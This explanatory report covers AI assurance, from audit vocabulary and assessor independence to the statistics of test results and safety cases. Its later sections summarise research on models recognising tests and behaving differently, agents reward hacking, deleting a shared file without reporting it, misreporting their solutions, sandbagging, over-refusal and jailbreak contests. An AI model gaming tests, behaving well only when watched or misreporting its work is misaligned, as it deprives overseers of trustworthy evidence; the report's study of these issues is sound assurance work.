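# AI assurance: evidence of safety, its use in regulation and liability, and its recognition across borders

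## What AI assurance is and who does it

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria, and reporting that evidence so that others can rely on it. Developers routinely test their systems for their own purposes. Testing becomes part of assurance when someone else must use the results to decide, for example, whether to buy the system, allow it on the market, insure it, or hold its maker responsible for an injury. These people seldom have the access or expertise to check the system themselves. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), divides the problem into two parts. Someone must find out whether the system deserves trust, then communicate that finding in a form people can use. When either step fails, people rely on a bad system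 or turn down a good one.

An act of assurance has five parts: a claim, a criterion, evidence, an assessor and a relying party. The claim is a specific statement about a system or an organisation. The criterion is the test for whether the claim holds, and may be a standard, a law, a numerical threshold or the company's own policy. The assessor examines the evidence for and against the claim and reaches a conclusion, and the relying party acts on that conclusion.

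The scheme comes from accounting, where practitioners divide it slightly differently, into a three-party relationship, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion. In ICAEW's *Three party relationship*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, the parties are the responsible party (here, the AI company), the practitioner who does the checking, and the users. The Australian definition in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014) adds that the conclusion is for users "other than the responsible party", which rules out a test that a company runs only to satisfy itself. CDEI explains that sufficiency concerns the quantity of evidence, while appropriateness concerns its relevance and reliability. For example, a hospital with a million test results from patients unlike its own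 has a lot of evidence, but little of it is appropriate.

Software engineers define a claim more strictly. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), a standard from three international engineering and standards bodies, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim, and a claim as a true-or-false statement about a defined property. The claim must give limits for the property's value and for the uncertainty about that value, and state the period and conditions for which it holds. "Our software is safe" doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't define "safe" or give any limits, period or conditions.

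AI assurance takes its name and basic form from accounting, but it also draws on product testing and safety engineering. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, traces modern financial audit to the nineteenth century, when large sums began to cross borders to pay for American railways. Product testing contributed laboratories that check goods against written standards. The mark of one of them, Underwriters Laboratories, appears on 22 billion products a year. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power developed hazard analysis and the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They also learned to examine organisations as well as machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, traced the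 Chernobyl disaster to human error and broken operating rules as well as the reactor's design. AI assurance also inherited a lasting misunderstanding from finance. Much of the public takes a clean audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud, but auditors undertake to give only "reasonable assurance".

### Three claims about one system

Suppose that a company in one country makes software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and that a dispatch service in another country uses it to decide which callers get an ambulance first. Mistakes differ greatly in cost. A sprained ankle near the top of the queue delays other people a little, while a cardiac arrest near the bottom may mean a death. The company makes three claims:

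1. The system seldom ranks a critical call too low.
2. The company follows its own safety procedures.
3. Those procedures are adequate.

The first claim is about how the software behaves, and it needs more detail before anyone can check it. A checkable version might cover calls from the dispatch service's own region over the coming year that turn out to involve cardiac arrest, stroke or severe bleeding, and claim that the current release will put fewer than one in a thousand of them below the top band. The most obvious evidence is a large set of recorded calls for which hospital records show what was wrong. The second claim is about the company's conduct, judged against its own policy, and an assessor would examine release records and incident logs and interview staff. The third claim has to be judged against a criterion from outside the company: a published standard, a legal duty, or the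 practice of comparable firms.

Evidence for one of these claims need not support another. Suppose the company's policy requires an engineer to listen to twenty critical calls before each release and confirm the rankings. An auditor could be almost certain that an engineer did so every time. The second claim would then be true but the third false, because a check of twenty calls has only about a 2 per cent chance of catching an error that occurs once in a thousand. The software might still do well on a large independent test. The first claim would then hold despite the weak procedures, but the next update could make it false without anyone at the company noticing. Conversely, a company that faithfully follows good procedures can still release a version that misjudges callers whose accent is missing from its recordings.

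Brundage and colleagues recognize the weakness of the second kind of claim. If a company says only "we thought about safety before deploying this system", confirming that it did so is worth little. They therefore want auditors to judge companies against outside standards and good practice, as well as verify what the companies say about themselves.

Most people in the field assume that procedures affect results. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present an assessment method that scores both, and they acknowledge that they assume the link between them. Proving it would need long studies across many fields. Good procedures are therefore some reason to expect the software to work well, especially versions that nobody has tested yet, but they are a poor substitute for counting the calls it misranks.

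### Evaluation, audit, certification and their neighbours

People in the field use several terms for assessment almost interchangeably, though the activities produce different things. The fullest set of definitions is in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. The definitions below of inspection, audit, certification and accreditation follow it, and the definition of evaluation follows Brundage and colleagues.

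| Activity | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring or analysing properties of a system, or of the organisation that runs it | Engineers run the software on 10,000 old calls and count the critical ones that it ranks too low. |
| Red teaming | Hunting for failures as an adversary would | Testers pose as whispering, confused or dishonest callers and try to push an urgent call down the queue. |
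| Inspection | Examining an object and judging whether it conforms, by detailed rules or by professional judgement | An inspector visits the dispatch room and checks that the installed version and its settings match the specification. |
| Audit | Examining evidence systematically against criteria fixed beforehand, and reporting a conclusion | An auditor samples a year of releases and reports whether each had the sign-offs that company policy requires. |
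| Certification | A third party's formal statement that something meets requirements | A certification body issues a certificate for the company's system of managing AI risks. |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a body is competent and impartial enough to assess others | A national accreditation body examines that certification body and approves it for this kind of work. |

An audit determines how far something meets requirements set in advance, whereas an evaluation can produce a score with no pass mark. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification, which is confirming whether a particular claim is true, and use "assessment" for either or both. Red teaming most closely resembles penetration testing in computer security, where experts attack a client's network with permission, combine small weaknesses into a serious breach, and give the client a ranked list of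 what to fix.

Outsiders most often confuse certification with accreditation. The emergency-call company can obtain a certificate from a certification body, which can itself obtain accreditation. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. This accreditation covers the certifiers' competence and does not assess AI products. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee.

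The words "assurance" and "audit" are more confusing, because careful writers use them in incompatible ways. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance broadly as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. It treats bias audits and compliance audits as assurance techniques, alongside risk assessment and mathematical proof. Kim and colleagues agree that audits are one part of assurance, but they describe audits as punitive examinations of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also covers the development process, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey by a British research institute, found no common vocabulary. It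 describes audits as usually taking place after a system is in use, but also counts checks on whether a development team completed the required processes as audits.

This report uses "assurance" as the broad term, as the UK guidance does. An audit is any systematic examination of evidence against criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. It can examine software or an organisation, before or after release. A narrower definition would exclude much of what Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do at frontier developers, such as reading board minutes and interviewing staff while a model is still in development. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence such an audit deserves.

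### Who assesses, and what they assess

ISO and IEC classify assessors by their relation to what they assess. In first-party assessment, the provider does the assessment itself, as when a company tests its emergency-call software and publishes the results. In second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest as a user, as when a dispatch service tries the software on its own recorded calls before signing a contract. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

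Under these definitions, a consultant whom the company hires, and who works on its behalf and under its control, carries out first-party assessment. Regulators who protect consumers count as second parties because they represent the interests of users. Other sources define the categories differently. Brundage and colleagues give testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as examples of third-party assessment. Kim and colleagues define a third party as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include another department of the same company. Here, "third-party" means independent of both the provider and the customer, because this stricter sense is the useful one for a buyer or a court.

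Each position has a weakness. A company knows its system best but has the most to gain from a good result, so outsiders cannot tell whether its account is faithful. CDEI therefore expects that first- and second-party assurance will often fall short. An independent assessor has less reason to favor the company but, as Brundage and colleagues observe, often lacks the access needed to judge the risk. A customer such as the dispatch service falls between the two. It knows its callers and staff better than anyone, but sees only as much of the software as the vendor allows.

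Most AI assurance work is currently not independent. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and describes third-party firms as a relatively small portion of it. It also acknowledges that the quality of the assurance these companies sell is unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) issues them.

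Assessors also differ in what they examine. Some examine a product, while others examine a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs its work. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, and the UK government's guidance recommends assessment against it for organisations that want to demonstrate good internal governance. If the emergency-call company held a certificate for this standard, it would mainly be evidence that the company follows its procedures. It would be evidence that those procedures are adequate only to the extent that the standard's requirements are sufficient. A buyer would be wrong to treat the certificate as a finding about misranked calls, because the assessor would have examined the company's management system rather than its product.

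One scheme can combine the two kinds of assessment. In the guidance's example of product certification, the certifier checks the product against the requirements for that product and also requires a consistently run management system, to give confidence that later production will conform. The second requirement matters more for software than for a product like a kettle, because the software version that the certifier tested may be replaced within weeks.

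### Who relies on the conclusion

Relying parties want different things from the same evidence. The dispatch service, as the buyer, needs to know how often the software will misrank critical calls from its own population, with its own staff using it, and whether that is better than what it does now. Its managers also need evidence they can pass on, because they will have to defend the purchase to a board and a regulator. The callers have no choice of software. CDEI lists affected individuals among the users of assurance and says they need to understand how a system affects them well enough to exercise their rights.

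A regulator checks whether a company meets each legal requirement that applies. An excellent error rate does not satisfy a requirement to keep records or to have a human supervisor. Regulators also need to know when an earlier finding is no longer true, because they have to act on systems already in use.

After a death, a judge will want to know what the company and the dispatch service knew at the time, what they did about it, and whether that was reasonable. A dated audit report on the version in use at the time could be central, while a fresh test of the current version may be of little help. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to be valuable here because the standard of care for deploying frontier AI is unsettled. A company with a record of following recognised practice has prepared part of its case before any harm occurs, and that record could help to clear it if it behaved responsibly.

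To set premiums, an insurer needs to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be, and above all to tell one applicant from another. If it cannot distinguish careful developers from careless ones, it must charge them the same premium. Careful developers then leave because they are overcharged for their risk, and the insurer is left with the careless ones, who are undercharged. Economists call this problem adverse selection. A single favorable report on the emergency-call software does little to solve it, because insurers need verified information in a standard form from many companies.

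Authorities abroad have to decide whether an assessment made under someone else's rules can count under their own. Sometimes a legal rule helps. Under the EU's presumption of conformity, for example, a product that follows certain standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. Without such a rule, the authority in the dispatch service's country must find out whether its own law recognises the criterion the assessor used, who vouches for the assessor, and whether the evidence fits local conditions. A competent laboratory in the company's home country may have tested the software thoroughly, but on callers who speak another language and with a definition of "critical" that the dispatch service does not use.

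## How test results support a safety claim

The emergency-call company's first claim is that its software will put fewer than one in a thousand critical calls below the top band. Suppose the company runs the current release on 3,000 recorded critical calls and finds no mistakes. How far this supports the claim depends partly on arithmetic, which is easy, and partly on how well the recordings represent the calls dispatchers will take next year, which is much harder to establish.

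### What a clean test shows

Let *p* be the true share of critical calls that the software ranks too low. If the test calls are independent of one another and come from the same population as future calls, the chance that the software ranks any one of them correctly is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it ranks all *n* correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The worse the software, the less likely a clean run. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that survives is the solution of

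(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 3,000 calls the bound is 0.1 per cent, which only just supports the claim. At that rate, a service that takes 50,000 critical calls a year would still have 50 of them ranked too low.

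A 95 per cent upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate means that software with a true rate of 0.1 per cent or more would complete the same tests without a failure at most one time in twenty. People often misread the bound as an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower, or as a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. That probability would also depend on how good such software usually is.

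A strict pass mark also turns away good products. Software that misranks one critical call in 10,000 is ten times better than the claim requires, yet it has about a 26 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 calls. And once the test turns up mistakes, the bound rises quickly:

| Misses in 3,000 calls | Observed rate | 95 per cent upper bound | Misses in 50,000 calls at that bound |
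|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 per cent | 50 |
| 1 | 0.03 per cent | 0.16 per cent | 79 |
| 3 | 0.10 per cent | 0.26 per cent | 129 |
| 10 | 0.33 per cent | 0.57 per cent | 283 |

With three misses the observed rate is exactly 0.1 per cent, but the bound is 0.26 per cent, because software that bad would still have three or fewer misses in 5 per cent of such tests. A test of about 7,800 calls with three misses would bring the bound back to 0.1 per cent. The company has to fix the size of the test beforehand. If it keeps adding calls until the figures look good, the risk of passing bad software will be higher than 5 per cent.

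Testing becomes impractical when the claimed failure rate is very low. To show a rate below one in a million, the company would need about three million critical calls without a mistake, which is sixty years of this service's traffic. The classic paper on this problem, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), observes that engineers often cannot demonstrate that the most critical software meets its requirements, even where it might. In a later retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted the original paper. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of failure-free running, or more than 340,000 years.

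*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Testing can support a claim that the chance of failure is one in a thousand, but claims about very rare disasters need other evidence too, such as an analysis of the design.

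### Ten versions of one call

Recordings of critical calls are scarce, so testers often make several versions of each one. Suppose the company had only 300 real calls and made ten versions of each by changing the voice, the background noise and the address. If the software misses one version because it doesn't recognise "an elephant on my chest" as a description of chest pain, it will probably miss the other nine too.

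If ρ is the correlation between the results for two versions of the same call, the variance of the number of misses in a group of *m* versions is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for *m* independent calls. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect and divide the sample size by it to get an effective sample size. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 3,000 tests count as roughly 545. The rule of three then gives a bound of 0.55 per cent, or 275 misses a year instead of 50. Correlated tests do provide less evidence than independent ones, but these figures are only a rough guide because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the chance of a run with no misses.

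Making more versions of each call would add little. At a correlation of 0.5, each real call counts as at most two tests however many versions the company makes, so 300 calls count as at most 600.

Estimating the correlation requires misses to compare, so a run without any provides no information about it. The company has to argue for a value based on how it built the test. More cautiously, it can count each real call once, which leaves 300 tests and a bound of 1 per cent.

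Repeated attempts weaken a result in a similar way. Software with a true rate of 0.1 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of a clean run, but a company that tries ten such releases, each on a fresh set of calls, has about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass. A reader who sees only the passing result can't tell how many releases the company tried. Testing on calls that engineers have already used to find and fix mistakes also weakens a result. The software has been adjusted to handle those calls, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones.

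### Next year's callers

The arithmetic also assumes that future calls will be like the test calls. Recordings from the company's home country may well differ from them, but even a test on the dispatch service's own recordings can hide poor performance on some kinds of call. If only 60 of the 3,000 calls came through an interpreter and the software ranked all 60 correctly, the bound for that group is about 5 per cent, fifty times the overall figure. A buyer who cares about those callers should ask for more of their calls in the test.

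The company might also leave out the worst cases by accident, because it uses hospital records to decide which calls were critical, and some patients die before they reach a hospital. Unless someone adds death records, the test will contain too few of the calls where a quick ambulance mattered most.

Results from random sampling support a safety claim even less when people are trying to make the system fail, because attackers look for the worst case and reuse it once they find it, instead of drawing calls at random. For example, an impatient caller may learn which phrases bring an ambulance sooner, and every false cardiac arrest at the top of the queue delays the response to a real one.

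The AI security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to get past the safeguards of AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, of which 157,308, or 2.8 per cent, succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success. In a contest in November 2026, 0.3 per cent of attempts on the most resistant model succeeded. By the same formula used for clean runs, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts at that rate has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and someone who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts.

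### Whether the test measures the right thing

Software that put every call in the top band would pass the company's test, because it would never rank a critical call too low. But it would be useless, because the dispatcher would be back to answering calls in the order they came in. The company therefore needs a second claim about how many minor calls the software ranks too high, and it needs to include minor calls in the test.

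Evaluators have often judged an AI model's safety by how often it refuses requests, but this doesn't show how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological research requests, compared refusal rates with Youden's *J*, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones that it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores zero. Kimi K2.6 refused the most often of any model in the study, yet its *J* was close to zero, so it barely separated the two kinds of request. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but separated harmful from harmless requests better.

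A test can also give a good result because it is broken. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests hidden in code, lists ten defects in its own testing software. Six made models look safer than they were, and one had the opposite effect. For example, the scoring program counted a model as refusing when the model had only repeated the coded text. The study points out that a broken safety test reports by default that no attack succeeded, and that nobody looks for a bug after a good result. The company's clean run deserves the same suspicion, because the scoring script would also have recorded no mistakes if it had crashed after the first call.

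One precaution is to plant errors and see whether the scoring catches them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Agents sometimes satisfy the automatic check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Human inspectors and AI judges both miss cases of this, so the benchmark builds known loopholes into its tasks and automatically records when an agent uses one.

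Testers who can't plant errors can still estimate how many the scoring misses. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and checked the monitor against examples that people had found by hand. Since the monitor may still miss some cases, the institute presents its cheating rates as lower bounds. In the emergency-call example, if the scoring detects only 80 per cent of misranked calls, a run of 3,000 calls with no detected errors gives an upper bound of 0.125 per cent on the error rate, which is too high to support the company's claim.

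### Models that recognise a test

An electric kettle works the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen, but a product that can detect when it is being tested may not. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to detect the test and run more cleanly during it. AI models can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, and some then behave differently. If the company built its ranking software on a large language model, the software might detect a test from a transcript with last year's date and no live caller.

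Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked twelve models to sort them. For each model they chose up to five questions that best brought out its ability, such as whether the requester already seems to know what a good answer looks like. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

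This experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked to. It does not show whether they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour by giving 35 fairly small open models 200 harmful requests in several versions that differed only in how they described the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, but with only 13.2 per cent when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response. Results hardly changed on harmless prompts that were identical in both conditions, so the drop was not measurement noise.

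Telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance even further, to 12.2 per cent, so the results do not establish that the models behaved better because they were being tested. It is safer to conclude that one sentence of context can change a measured safety rate by about a third, and that a test result is specific to the wording used in the test.

In a more recent experiment with stronger models, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) put two of Anthropic's models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. It made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 against 53 per cent. The findings come from a couple of days' work in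 a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. But the nearly fivefold difference for Fable 5.2 matters a great deal to anyone relying on the lower figure, because if a model can work out for itself that it is in a benchmark, its cheating rate on an ordinary benchmark will be closer to 7 per cent.

Recognising a test can make a model look safer or less safe. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, identified internal activity linked to test awareness in several open models and increased or reduced it. In one model, Qwen3, reducing it raised the share of harmful tasks the model carried out from 20 to 42 per cent. In another, QwQ, increasing it raised the share from 36 to 56 per cent, perhaps because the model treated the task as an exercise without consequences. An assessor therefore can't correct for test recognition by adding a fixed margin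 to every result.

Some evidence suggests that test awareness has a smaller effect on models' behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because it appeared to recognise the evaluation. Both can be true because models and tests differ, so a relying party needs to know the size and direction of the effect for the model in question. Developers don't always provide this information. Anthropic's reviewers judged that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of their audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the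 effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes one partial remedy, a method that suppresses a model's internal signs of test awareness during the test. Its developers trained a model to write code one way under evaluation and another way in use. When they applied the method during evaluation, the model wrote code as it did in use. Assessors often lack the access to a model's internals that the method requires.

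The dispatch service can more simply run the software silently on live calls while dispatchers work as before, then compare its rankings with what the hospitals find. Because the calls are real, there is no test for the software to detect. At 50,000 critical calls a year, the service would collect 3,000 in about three weeks.

### What cheating rates license

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, and one of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Of the 20 models in the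 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

A company choosing an agent for this kind of work has good reason to prefer one from the bottom of that range to one from the top, because sampling error could not plausibly explain so large a gap. Smaller differences mean much less. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, and the next company's best model, Gemini 4 Neon, has a rate of 8.0 per cent.

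The rates don't predict how often an agent will cheat when a customer uses it. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to see whether agents would cheat, and a customer's work may offer more or fewer chances to do so. An average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happens in. A rate of 4 per cent could come from an agent that cheats occasionally in every scenario, or from one that cheats every time in a single scenario and never in the other 24. The second agent would serve a customer badly if their work resembled that one scenario.

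Other tests of the same models give different numbers. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are tied at 4.1 per cent on the tracker. On the unfinished benchmark that peralice helps to run, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. Both results could be correct, because the tests use different sets of temptations and a model has no single cheating rate that applies to both.

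An agent's behaviour also depends on the agents it works with, so a low rate of cheating when it works alone is weak evidence of how it will behave in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

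A high cheating rate is more informative than a low one. An agent that cheats in half its runs certainly can and does cheat, whatever the faults of the test. A rate near zero may mean that the agent seldom cheats, that it recognised the test, or that the scoring missed what it did. peralice nearly made the last mistake with Fable 5.2. The model's descriptions of its solutions were so reassuring that the automatic grader's warnings seemed to be false alarms, until a closer look showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code.

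### Joining the evidence to the claim

By now the company's clean run has acquired a long list of conditions, and a safety case is a way of writing them down. Its author breaks the main claim into narrower ones until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support directly. The author also states what each step assumes, and lists the defeaters, which are reasons why the inference could fail even if the evidence is correct. A short case for the emergency-call software might look like this:

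- **Main claim.** Over the coming year, the current release will put fewer than one in a thousand of this service's critical calls below the top band.
  - **Claim A.** The release misranks fewer than one in a thousand calls of the kind in the test.
    - Evidence: it ranked 3,000 recorded critical calls correctly, each from a different incident.
    - Assumption: the recordings played no part in developing the software.
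    - Defeater: an engineer used some of them to correct an earlier release.
  - **Claim B.** Next year's critical calls will be like the test calls.
    - Evidence: the recordings match last year's calls in language, age of patient and type of emergency.
    - Assumption: the region's population will change little in a year.
    - Defeater: the service starts to accept text messages, and the test contained none.
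  - **Claim C.** The scoring would have caught a misranked call.
    - Evidence: testers planted 50 wrong rankings and the scoring flagged them all.
    - Assumption: hospital records identify every critical call.
    - Defeater: patients who died before reaching a hospital are missing from the records.
  - **Claim D.** The software behaves in use as it did in the test.
    - Evidence: an inspector confirmed that the installed version and settings are the ones tested.
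    - Assumption: the software does not respond to signs that a call is a recording.
    - Defeater: in a month of silent running on live calls, it ranks more critical calls too low than it did in the test.

The 3,000 calls give a bound of almost exactly one in a thousand, so any doubt about claims B, C or D is enough to leave the main claim unsupported. Twice as many calls would halve the bound and leave some margin for that doubt. Claim C is also weaker than it looks, because by the rule of three, a test with 50 planted errors shows only that the scoring misses fewer than about 6 per cent of errors like those.

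Doubts about the lower claims also add up, which a table of test scores would not show. A reader who is 95 per cent sure of each of the four claims may be only 80 per cent sure that all four are true, if the doubts don't overlap.

A defeater doesn't always invalidate the main claim. The company can investigate the defeater and show that it doesn't apply, for example by searching its development records for the 3,000 recordings. It can also narrow the claim to exclude text messages. Or it can disclose that the doubt is unresolved, so the dispatch service knows what risk it is taking.

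### The Nimrod Review

The main objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Someone who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will find some. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft type the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, which was that fuel could reach a hot pipe. Its preparers assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown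 successfully for some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what everyone already believed.

An AI developer writes its safety case when it has already spent a great deal on a model and wants to release it. It can too readily treat months of use without a disaster as evidence that the model is safe, as happened with the Nimrod's thirty years of flying.

Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He did not conclude that the armed forces should give up safety cases, but he proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep people's minds on what could go wrong. Defenders of the method similarly argue that the reviewer's job is to attack the argument, and that a written argument is easier to attack than a stack of reports.

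A reviewer of the emergency-call software could start by assuming that it is dangerous and asking how it could still have ranked 3,000 calls correctly. Perhaps the recordings leaked into development, the scoring script failed, or the software puts nearly every call in the top band. Someone can check each of these explanations in a day or two. A reviewer who starts by asking whether the documents are complete may never think of these explanations.

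This reply describes good reviewing correctly but doesn't ensure that it happens. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, and the review criticised QinetiQ too. Challenging the argument takes time, access and a willingness to disappoint the people who commissioned the work. Without these, a list of defeaters can become a form to fill in, with long answers to the easy ones and no mention of the dangerous one.

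### Safety arguments for frontier models

Frontier developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind about their own models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, in eight numbered claims and a section on limitations. Some claims concern monitoring and other protections around the models. Others concern the models themselves, including that they are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and is still unknown to the company. Another claim is that the company has considered the right threats, which is often left unstated in safety cases.

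The second of these shows how such an argument can support a stronger conclusion than some of its parts do alone. It rests on four claims, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with training that researchers deliberately designed to go wrong, the way the company trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. The company rates two of the four as showing only that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", but concludes from all four together that it is "very unlikely".

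Combining lines of evidence strengthens a safety claim to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If three arguments each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model, and those chances are independent, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If one flaw undermines all three, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, is such a flaw because it could distort the alignment tests of earlier models as well as those of the current one. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

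Another kind of safety argument is that a model can't do serious harm because it lacks the ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on this argument for biological and chemical weapons. The company judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon. A model that recognises a test could undermine this argument by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Since the evidence would consist of the model's failures, the assessor would have to show that it had really tried. Li and colleagues conclude that any safety case based on an easily recognisable benchmark has to allow for models behaving differently when they recognise a test, and they want developers to publish recognition scores beside the results.

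The same system card reports that in September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. A regulator or insurer still using the earlier assessment would have been relying on a conclusion that Anthropic no longer held. A safety case therefore needs a date and a list of events that require it to be reviewed. For the emergency-call software, the list would include every new release and the first death after a low ranking.

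## What auditors examine and how sure they can be

Most of the evidence behind a developer's safety case is inside the company: the model, the records of how engineers trained and tested it, and the people who decided to release it. How much an outside auditor can conclude depends on how much access the company gives.

### Five kinds of access

In early 2024, outsiders who tested the leading AI models could usually do little more than send them inputs and read the outputs. Some companies wanted to keep access that limited. Google had told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which set out what auditors could find with more access.

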